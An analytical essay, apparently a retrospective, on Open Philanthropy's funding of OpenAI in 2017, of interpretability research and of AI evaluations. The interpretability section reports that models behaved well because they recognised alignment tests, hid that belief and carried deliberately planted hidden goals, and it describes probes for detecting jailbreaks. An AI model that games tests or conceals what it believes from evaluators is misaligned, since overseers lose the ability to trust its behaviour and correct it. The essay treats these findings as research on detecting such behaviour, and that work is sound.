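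Nobody has shown whether the grant made powerful AI arrive sooner or later. The money paid for research that made AI more capable, and some of that research later attracted Microsoft. But if the investor is right, the grant also let OpenAI remain a pure charity for some months longer, which delayed the much larger sums that came with the for-profit arm. OpenAI's current chair, Bret Taylor, testified that he wasn't sure OpenAI would exist as it does today without Microsoft's investment, according to Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI*. The grant equalled 3 per cent of Microsoft's first payment, and it probably changed when OpenAI turned to investors by less than a year.

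### What the board seat changed

Open Philanthropy had written that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, so a verdict should depend more on Karnofsky's influence than on the cash.

The best evidence that Karnofsky tried to use his board seat dates from September 2017, six months into the grant. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a summary of a conversation with Altman that Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, sent to Musk. Altman had said that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything, but Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. The account reached Musk third-hand and came through Altman, who was telling him at the time that OpenAI could continue as a charity. If the account is accurate, Karnofsky was already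 using the seat as Open Philanthropy had intended.

His success didn't last. That autumn, Brockman and Sutskever assured Musk that they wanted to continue as a non-profit, but in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The board approved the subsidiary after Musk left. Altman didn't say in his testimony how Karnofsky voted.

A bigger offer might have postponed the change but probably wouldn't have prevented it. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Musk told Altman in December 2018 that even several hundred million wouldn't be enough to compete with Google, and that OpenAI needed billions a year. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away a little over $5 billion through Good Ventures across all the causes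 they support. At the trial Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion from donors. Altman replied that he couldn't have got $200 billion into a non-profit, referring to the value of the foundation's stake in the company. It is hard to argue that Open Philanthropy's mistake was to give too little, because keeping OpenAI a charity at the scale its founders wanted would have taken more money than Open Philanthropy had.

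Karnofsky had less to change about OpenAI's openness than people thought in 2017. The trial exhibits include a January 2016 exchange, over a year before the grant, in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk that giving powerful AI away was dangerous and linked to a Slate Star Codex post. Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. This confirms Open Philanthropy's impression that it had no clear disagreement with OpenAI about openness, but it also means the partnership deserves little credit for OpenAI's later secrecy.

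Supporters of the grant say the board seat made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. The investor who discussed it with Karnofsky described his role as raising safety and governance concerns and getting the other leaders to spend time on them. That is plausible, and OpenAI's April 2018 charter lists long-term safety among its principles. But Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI and cared about the same things, and the public documents don't separate Karnofsky's contribution from theirs. Insiders' silence is also weak evidence, because directors have duties of confidentiality and, until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

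In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment over four years, and one supporter thought this alone showed that the grant had been worthwhile. A sceptic pointed out that the promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by then. If the computing power used in training grows 4.2-fold a year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount is only about 0.06 per cent of the 2027 amount. OpenAI broke up the team responsible in 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at the company, testified that it became more focused on products and eventually eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. OpenAI still does safety research, so this doesn't show that Karnofsky's board seat achieved nothing, but it does suggest that whatever he achieved didn't last on its own.

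Critics most often cite the failed dismissal of Altman. If Karnofsky recommended Toner as his successor, as some observers have guessed, the grant deserves part of the credit or blame for what happened. One supporter wrote the day after the dismissal that the grant still looked like a good bet, but feared that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful laboratory or, as happened within days, come back and remove the safety-minded directors.

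Altman's return does not show that the seat was never worth anything. For two or three days many people thought he might be gone, and prediction market prices implied a serious chance of it. If the grant would have been a triumph had he stayed away, his return alone is a weak reason to call it worthless. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lacked the support of the staff, many of whom owned a stake in the for-profit arm, and of Microsoft, which could offer everyone a job. Even people who shared the directors' worries had reasons to oppose them. Campbell testified to having backed Altman's return only out of fear that OpenAI would otherwise collapse and Microsoft would absorb what was left.

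The decision to create the for-profit arm therefore mattered more than the crisis of 2023. Once OpenAI depended on investors and its staff had a financial stake in its growth, a board of safety-minded people could use its main power only by risking the whole organisation. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI made that decision.

The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 also ended Karnofsky's time on the board. He had to leave when his wife co-founded a competitor, four years before OpenAI settled its final structure. Few people seem to have considered this risk; the usual worry was that friendship would bias the decision to make the grant. One defender of the original decision argues that $30 million was a fair price for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, and that the real blunder was doing so little to keep it.

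### Best grant or obvious mistake?

Karnofsky's own verdict is hard to establish. Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the grant in an interview for his podcast, published in early 2023, before the board crisis. In Patel's transcript, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". Taken literally, this places the grant somewhere in the middle. But the sentence reads more naturally without the "don't", which would mean he considered it one of the better ones.

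The context favours the positive reading. Karnofsky had just said that helping with OpenAI's early decisions was important and had brought benefits, then added, "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that hadn't worked out. The "but" makes sense only if he thought the grant had worked out. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, and that OpenAI had contributed to it. He also thought that OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. Nobody can observe that other company, and the comparison is a stronger defence of OpenAI than of the grant.

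Another supporter went further in 2023, calling the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made in terms of counterfactual impact. The supporter argued that the seat made it much easier to influence OpenAI, that this influence had strengthened OpenAI's interest in alignment, and that $30 million was a low price. The supporter thought the main drawback was that the grant acted as an endorsement and encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to take jobs at OpenAI, but considered that probably good on balance too.

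A critic objected that this left out the most obvious harm, that the grant might have sped up a dangerous race. The supporter replied that the money had hardly mattered, but that people at OpenAI motivated by effective altruism or concern for the long-term future had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years. The supporter admitted that this estimate was higher than most, and added that most of these people would have worked there without the grant.

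If staff from the movement brought powerful AI forward by years, the grant's endorsement of OpenAI would have had a larger effect than its money even if it influenced only a few careers. Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement, because it barely needed the money. The trial has since shown that OpenAI needed the money more than he thought, but his worry about the endorsement still looks justified.

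In 2024 a critic made the harshest criticism so far, arguing that the grant had been obviously bad from the start and that everyone involved in it should lose some credibility. The critic said OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, which was predictable because companies and individuals very rarely turn down enormous profits and power. In the critic's view, the partnership had failed to give the board real control, had given OpenAI a reputation for caution, and had steered people into working there. The same money could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI in 2017 for about ten years.

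A defender replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't made the grant to help OpenAI go faster, so showing that OpenAI is harmful doesn't show that the grant was. To call it an obvious mistake, a critic must show that the expected influence wasn't worth the expected harm given what people knew in 2017. The defender also made the point about the prediction markets, and the critic answered that Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI far better than people betting on a website. That is true, but Open Philanthropy learned most of this after making the grant, by having a director on OpenAI's board.

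Other participants noted that Open Philanthropy had called general support for OpenAI likely to be beneficial "on its own". It therefore can't defend itself by saying that it saw the money only as the price of a board seat. Its expectation that the money would do some good is open to the same objections as OpenAI itself.

The case for funding MIRI instead of OpenAI is weaker than it looked in 2017. MIRI got $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, and its largest programme failed. Doubling that sum would probably have paid for more research of a kind that MIRI's leaders gave up on. But it wouldn't have helped build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so someone who thinks the OpenAI grant did net harm would still prefer giving the money to MIRI, or leaving it unspent.

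People also disagreed about how to investigate. One commenter recommended doing it without blaming anyone, as engineering teams do when they study accidents, because people who fear punishment hide what went wrong. Another replied that this works when a manager can order an inquiry, but that it was unclear who Karnofsky would have to answer to. The unpublished review illustrates why both have a point. Only Open Philanthropy could have written a good account of the partnership, and nobody could require it to do so.

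### How a few assumptions reverse the answer

During the 2023 exchange, the supporter tried to quantify the trade-off. The supporter thought the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it made the race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, but that the real speed-up was probably far larger. The critic's instinct was that a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh the 5 per cent gain in focus, though a decent counterargument could have changed the critic's mind.

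OpenAI gains 5,000 units of attention for each unit of speed in the first case and 50 in the second. If a trade is worth making whenever the ratio is above, say, 100, then the supporter is right about the first case and the critic is right about the second. They may have disagreed only about how much the grant sped things up, not about values.

These percentages are easier to judge as lengths of time. The conversion assumes that powerful AI would have arrived 15 years after the grant, and that a 1 per cent speed-up removes 1 per cent of those years. Including the supporter's estimate for the movement's staff in the same table requires a guess at what share of the staff's effect the grant caused.

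| Assumed effect of the grant | Time lost | Speed-up | Ratio, if attention rose by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supporter's example | 79 minutes | 0.001% | 5,000 |
| 1% of a six-month speed-up by staff | 1.8 days | 0.033% | 150 |
| The critic's example | 5.5 days | 0.1% | 50 |
| 1% of a three-year speed-up by staff | 11 days | 0.2% | 25 |
| 10% of a three-year speed-up by staff | 110 days | 2% | 2.5 |

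With a threshold of 100, the grant does good in the first two rows and harm in the others. Even if the grant accounts for only a hundredth of the effect of staff, the supporter's own range for that effect includes values on both sides of the threshold. So anyone who accepts that range and that threshold can't be confident that the grant was good, let alone that it was Open Philanthropy's best.

The threshold is a guess, and it depends on who builds the most powerful systems. More attention to alignment at OpenAI helps mainly if OpenAI builds them, whereas a faster race leaves everyone with less time. An extra 5 per cent of attention there was worth a good deal when OpenAI was one of two or three serious contenders, but it is worth less now that Anthropic, Google and others compete with it. But rivals can also adopt a method that OpenAI discovers, which makes its attention more valuable.

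The 5 per cent may also not have lasted. If attention rose only while Karnofsky was a director, from 2017 to 2021, the average over 15 years is about 1.3 per cent, and every ratio in the table falls by nearly three-quarters. The second row then drops to 40 and goes from favouring the grant to counting against it. Karnofsky's own view weakens the case further, because he expected safety research to become much more productive as powerful AI came closer. That implies extra attention in 2018 was worth less than the same attention in 2026, when nobody from Open Philanthropy sat on the board.

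Attention and speed also overlap. The technique that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from human preferences was alignment research, and OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. The result was a better-behaved system and a hugely popular product that attracted investment and competitors. If the seat led OpenAI to do more research of this kind, some of the 5 per cent should be counted on the opposite side of the assessment.

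If the grant mainly delayed the for-profit arm, its cash may have slowed the race slightly instead of speeding it up. The critics would then have to rely entirely on the effects of the endorsement, for which the evidence is weakest. People can describe friends who joined OpenAI because the movement seemed to approve of it, but nobody has counted them or worked out how many would have joined anyway.

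### What Open Philanthropy could have known

None of this shows that the grant was obviously bad when Open Philanthropy made it. The claim that OpenAI would inevitably chase profits is easier to make now than in March 2017, when it was a charity with no shareholders. Some of the most damaging evidence didn't exist yet, including Brockman's notes from that November, in which he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions". Four former colleagues told the court that Altman had lied to or misled them, which bears on Open Philanthropy's belief that it shared values with OpenAI's leaders. But Altman disagreed with them, and their testimony mostly concerns later events.

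But Open Philanthropy could have found out in 2017 that OpenAI's structure was unsettled. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit as early as November 2015. In May 2016, Brockman told him that OpenAI might earn revenue one day. That December, three months before the grant, Musk wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been the wrong move, because OpenAI lacked urgency. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit entity. These were private messages, and Karnofsky may never have seen them. Still, a donor about to supply almost a third of an organisation's yearly income could reasonably ask how much of the pledged billion was in writing, and what would happen if the rest didn't come.

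Open Philanthropy could also have asked whether it needed to buy its influence. In June 2015, when Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk, he suggested five people to govern it, including Dustin Moskovitz. Nothing came of this, but it shows that Altman wanted Open Philanthropy's main donor involved almost two years before the grant. The investor who defended the grant recalled that Altman's invitation in 2017 was friendly and that he would not have resented a refusal. If so, the seat may have been available for much less than $30 million, although a director who had brought no money would have had less leverage over OpenAI.

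The terms are the easiest part of the decision to criticise without hindsight. Open Philanthropy gave general support and relied on persuasion. OpenAI stated in a court filing that its tax returns and audited accounts recorded no donor-restricted gifts of the kind that could create a charitable trust. Its lawyer made the same argument against Musk, telling the jury that "no restrictions were placed" on his donations, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A funder that cared mainly about governance could have asked for a say in any change of structure, or for the right to choose Karnofsky's successor. OpenAI might have refused in 2017, when it still expected most of the billion. Refusing would have been harder in 2018, when Musk had left, money was short and, if Open Philanthropy was paying in yearly instalments, part of the $30 million was still to come.

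## 2021 to 2026: how interpretability won funding and what it delivered

Around the time Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI ran out, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that was trying to read neural networks the way an engineer reads computer code. He had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016 and had done similar research at Google. He continued the work at Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021.

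### Companies went first

Olah's team published its first series of articles, on networks that classify images, between March 2020 and April 2021. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals on deep learning systems. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) explain in *Interpretability* that they ran the request and Olah wrote the part on interpretability. Anyone, including people in industry, could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists papers on language models from December 2021 onwards.

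Open Philanthropy was paying for more of the work that companies had already started, and a company founder had written the specification. Some of the $30 million for OpenAI may also have paid for the early work, but Open Philanthropy hadn't chosen that work.

The amounts are hard to pin down because most of the relevant grants weren't only for interpretability.

| Grant from Open Philanthropy | Amount | Purpose |
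|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, 2021 | $9,420,000 | General support |
| Awards under the 2021 request | $15,700,072 | Several research directions |
| Redwood Research, August 2022 | $10,700,000 | General support |
| Redwood Research, 2023 | $5,300,000 | General support |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Interpretability |

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the awards under the request at $14.5 million in April 2022, and the total later rose to $15.7 million. Five of the 23 named recipients worked on interpretability, including David Bau at Northeastern University and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If all 23 received equal shares, those five got about $3.4 million. Redwood was a new non-profit when Open Philanthropy first supported it, and none of its general support was reserved for interpretability.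 The only grant in the table that was wholly for interpretability, described in Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*, also paid for course materials and a mentorship programme. Together these grants put between $4 million and $30 million into interpretability, depending on how much of its funding Redwood spent on it.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals again, this time for technical safety research in general. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 areas. Several of these involved studying models' internals, such as monitoring their internal activity and building benchmarks for interpretability methods. Other philanthropists entered the field later. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for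 new ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI models.

By then interpretability was already an established field. Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for a podcast in 2025, says it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

### The case that funders accepted

Olah began his argument with the limits of testing. Developers can test for a problem they anticipate and train the model to avoid it, but they can't do that for a problem nobody has thought of. A model might also understand that it is in training and behave well only until training is over. More tests wouldn't help much then, because the model would behave well during them too.

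Programmers deal with a milder version of this in ordinary software partly by reading the code. Nobody can read a neural network that way, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training. Olah compared these numbers to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. If researchers could translate them back into algorithms that people understand, an auditor might find a plan to mislead users before the model acted on it.

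There was some evidence that this could work. Researchers examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and found neurons that responded to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes. One neuron that responded to LGBT themes made the model more likely to choose the phrase "I feel accepted". Most research on bias looked only at race and gender, so by reading the network, the researchers had found something few people would have tested for.

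But the successes were small in scale. According to Olah, the best-understood network was an image classifier called InceptionV1, and researchers had explained about 30 per cent of its neurons. The largest mechanism worked out in detail contained about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-3, then a leading language model, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped that networks would have regularities that made them simpler to understand. For instance, many neurons in the early layers of an image network do the same job at different angles, and noticing this had simplified some mechanisms by a factor of up to 50. Closing the gap would have required almost four successive simplifications of that size.

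Bergal and Beckstead acknowledged all this in their request and called full understanding an aspirational goal. Paul Christiano, another of the 2016 advisers, commented that he hadn't worked in the area but was very excited about it, even studies of small parts of a model, because it might provide compelling warnings of future risks.

The request also required methods to have a plausible path to a complete account of how a network works and not to assume in advance what the network was computing. Applicants didn't have to show that a method would catch problems better than a simpler one.

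### Reading a circuit

Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, and passes it to neurons in the next layer through connections of different strengths. To read a circuit, a researcher first works out what individual neurons respond to, for example from the pictures that activate them most. In InceptionV1, one neuron responds to wheels, and another in a later layer responds to cars. The researcher then looks at the connections between the two, which are positive only towards the bottom of the car neuron's field of view, where cars have their wheels. The connections amount to a rule that a wheel low in the picture is evidence of a car. A circuit is a group of neurons linked by rules like this.

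In 2022 researchers at Redwood found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a small, early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". It took the team a good deal of work to trace this one behavior to 26 components. Some detect which name appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, August 2023) criticised the whole programme. Its main objection was that anything interpretability could achieve can probably be achieved more easily without it. For example, researchers worried about deception could set up situations that tempt a model to deceive and watch what it does. Even a complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't show whether it deceives users, because a model can know about lies, and be able to lie, without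 ever lying to a user. The post also complained that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other safety work, and guessed that Redwood had given it up because other methods worked better. If that guess was right, little of the $5.3 million that Redwood received from Open Philanthropy in 2023 went to interpretability.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. Soares had defended agent foundations in much the same way, and he too had cited only successes. But the comparison suits interpretability better, because its researchers were at least studying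 the systems that companies were building. Ngo did agree that, going by the post's figures, too many junior people were probably working on interpretability.

### Splitting neurons into features

A more immediate problem with reading circuits neuron by neuron was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron for "female" activates one for "nurse" and suppresses one for "doctor", that looks like bias. But if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls, an auditor can't tell what the connection between them means.

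A popular explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they use combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. When the first and second are active together, they mean "cat"; the first and third mean "chair", and the second and third mean "bread". Only the pairs have meanings, and researchers call such a combination a feature.

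A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for features automatically. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model they want to study and record the activations at one layer, which gives them a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The autoencoder converts each list into a much longer one, in which every entry stands for a possible feature, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the longer one. If x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one and f the list of features, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

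|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the entries in f)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. A person or another AI then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The second term pushes the autoencoder to explain activations with few features. Suppose the example has a fourth concept, "river", which activates all three neurons equally. If every neuron has an activation of 2, the text might be about a cat, a chair and bread, each at strength 1, or only about a river, at strength 2. Both explanations rebuild the activations perfectly, but training favors the river because it needs one feature instead of three. This is a sensible guess if most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model represents.

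In October 2023 Anthropic reported that the method worked on a toy language model, splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. One responded to mentions of God. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted up to 34 million features. Some seemed related to deception and flattery. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

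These results changed some minds. In a later review of the 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël admitted being surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked and having been too confident that listing a model's features was infeasible. Charbel-Raphaël also withdrew most of an earlier worry that interpretability would help companies build more powerful AI, but still couldn't name an interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

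The autoencoders also left a lot out. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in activations, and the other 35 per cent could easily include the activity behind what a model does in a rare and dangerous situation. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who had defended the field against Charbel-Raphaël, wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

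A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

### A simple probe does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether the tool was useful for safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those that used a "jailbreak", a text meant to trick the model into complying.

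The researchers compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples already labelled harmful or harmless. The autoencoder's version did the same with only a few features instead of the raw activations.

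The team trained both on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included kinds of jailbreaks that weren't in the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty sentence in capitals. The researchers expected features to do better on these prompts because they thought a detector that relies on a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

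Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, with a 99.9 per cent chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. About 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A full linear probe also lost 4 or 5 percentage points on unfamiliar prompts when the researchers gave it the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

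The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because its features had shown the team that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, so a detector could do well just by looking for question marks. The researchers fixed this before the final test, which presumably helped the probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws, and that probes generally beat autoencoders across many other datasets. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished whenever they found a stronger method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this paper and the earlier comparison, so the two aren't fully independent.

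DeepMind's team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, because nothing guarantees that "harmful intent" is a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. Marks also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability when it serves only as a detector, since nobody learns from it how the model works. On that view, the result was bad news for interpretability in general, not just for autoencoders. Nanda answered that he hadn't changed his mind because of one experiment alone. Several other practical tests had failed, the features had many defects, and he thought good uses for a powerful tool shouldn't be so hard to find.

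The experiment bears only indirectly on the case that funders had accepted in 2021. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can use it only for a problem they already know about, whereas Olah's argument was mainly about problems that nobody had anticipated. An autoencoder needs no labels and could in principle reveal those too, and DeepMind's team agreed that it was useful for that sort of discovery. When Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to find it, autoencoders helped, but Marks later noted that a straightforward search of the model's training data did well at the same task.

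### Lower aims

Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. That December, his Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers should instead choose a practical safety problem they can study in current models, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works. The team thought it had made significant tactical errors with autoencoders by judging progress by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. Those scores kept improving, but nobody knew how good they had to be.

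The team's main example came from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The rate of bad behaviour in its standard alignment tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at noticing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of activations that went with suspecting a test. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

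This is close to what Olah had promised in 2021. Researchers exposed something the model's behaviour had hidden by working on its internals. The evidence is not conclusive, because interfering with a model's activations can cause bad behaviour as well as uncover it, and DeepMind's team acknowledged that telling the two apart is a core difficulty. People were surprised by how little understanding the method took. The researchers got the pattern by comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

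*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this change, arguing that if every project has to beat simple methods at a practical task, research will survive for passing that test rather than for producing understanding. Autoencoders also remain in use, and Anthropic's researchers called them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* (2026).

The ambitious programme may revive. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, reported that about 90 per cent of the neurons in a preliminary study of a large language model had one main function. If so, researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and autoencoders partly addressed the wrong problem. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata had earlier left the field pessimistic, and Olah had warned that much of a network might be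 "effectively unobservable dark matter". In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi judged the work important but overhyped. Even if researchers knew each neuron's main function, they would still have to work out how billions of connections between neurons produce a decision.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's most useful recent tool. Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool reconstructs activations, but it does so from ordinary text instead of a list of features. One copy of a language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and reward a description only if it carries enough information for the second copy to use. Kantamneni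 had shown the year before that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes.

Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data that had made the search so effective in the earlier exercise. A weakness of the tool is that training rewards its descriptions for being informative to another AI, even if they are false. The tool can produce false claims, so Anthropic's researchers checked its findings by other methods.

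*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations directly and investigations into why a model misbehaved. Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what they write. This has made Olah's 2021 worry more pressing, although his original answer to it now looks further off.

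### What kind of mistake, if any?

Hardly anyone now argues that interpretability research did net harm, so funding it is unlikely to have been harmful on balance. The criticism that the field put too much into sparse autoencoders is well supported, because the DeepMind researchers who made it were describing their own work. But it applies mostly to companies. Anthropic and DeepMind themselves paid for much of the autoencoder research, and Open Philanthropy made its 2021 awards before the method became popular. Even the top of the range, $30 million over several years, is less than the $40 million Open Philanthropy planned to spend on technical safety in five months of 2025.

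Funders are more responsible for how many junior researchers went into interpretability. Critics and defenders of the field agreed in 2023 that it was attracting too many of them, and a grant for courses and mentoring draws in more. As with MIRI's unpublished programme, the time capable people spent may have been a greater loss than the money.

Open Philanthropy may have ranked interpretability too high, but it can't have considered it the only serious option, because its 2021 request for proposals led to more awards for truthful AI and for techniques to improve human feedback than for interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël maintains that evaluations and companies' safety policies have reduced risk more than interpretability has. Whether that is right depends on what the evaluations and policies achieved.

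The case that Open Philanthropy misranked methods within interpretability is stronger. Its 2021 request favoured complete explanations and disfavoured any method that starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen. Linear probes start that way, and so did the technique that exposed Sonnet 4.5. Open Philanthropy had a decent reason for this condition, since such methods can't find what nobody is looking for, and companies were likely to try cheap ones anyway. But probes were already familiar in 2021, and asking applicants how their method would compare with one would have taken almost no effort. DeepMind's team thinks it would have learned much faster if it had asked itself that question at the start. Open Philanthropy was inviting work on monitoring and benchmarks by 2025, before DeepMind published its result.

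I think the original bet was sound but its first aim was too ambitious. Olah gave funders a good reason to look inside networks but a much weaker reason to expect a complete explanation, and so far only that expectation has been disappointed. It is less clear how much credit philanthropists deserve, because Anthropic paid for the work on Sonnet 4.5 and for the tool that turns activations into text. Their contribution is easier to see in the people who did the research. Arthur Conmy helped find the GPT-2 circuit at Redwood before joining DeepMind's team, and Marks worked with Bau at Northeastern before moving to Anthropic. Both companies could have hired other people, but there were very few to choose from when Open Philanthropy made its first grants.

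## 2022 to 2026: how evaluations won funding and whether they reduce risk

Evaluators can test a model without being able to explain how it works. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, started a small team under Beth Barnes to find out whether language models could do dangerous things on their own. The team tried early versions of its tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2023 it became a separate non-profit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

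### Who paid for the tests

METR got its first very large sum from outside the usual AI safety donors. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's website also names Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters, but not Open Philanthropy, which supported Canary through RAND instead. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies the funder's grants database, records a gift to RAND of $10 million over three years in September 2025.

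Open Philanthropy's own money for evaluations went mainly to other groups. It helped start Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023 that tests whether models deceive people. Late that year it also requested proposals for benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser to pursue an open-ended goal. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project, and had granted $25 million when it closed the request in July 2024. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, received $547,452 to build web-based tasks based on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

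A much larger grant went to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support with $68 million over three years. Epoch AI lists earlier grants from the same funder totaling $25.1 million from June 2022 to July 2026, so the yearly amount has more than tripled.

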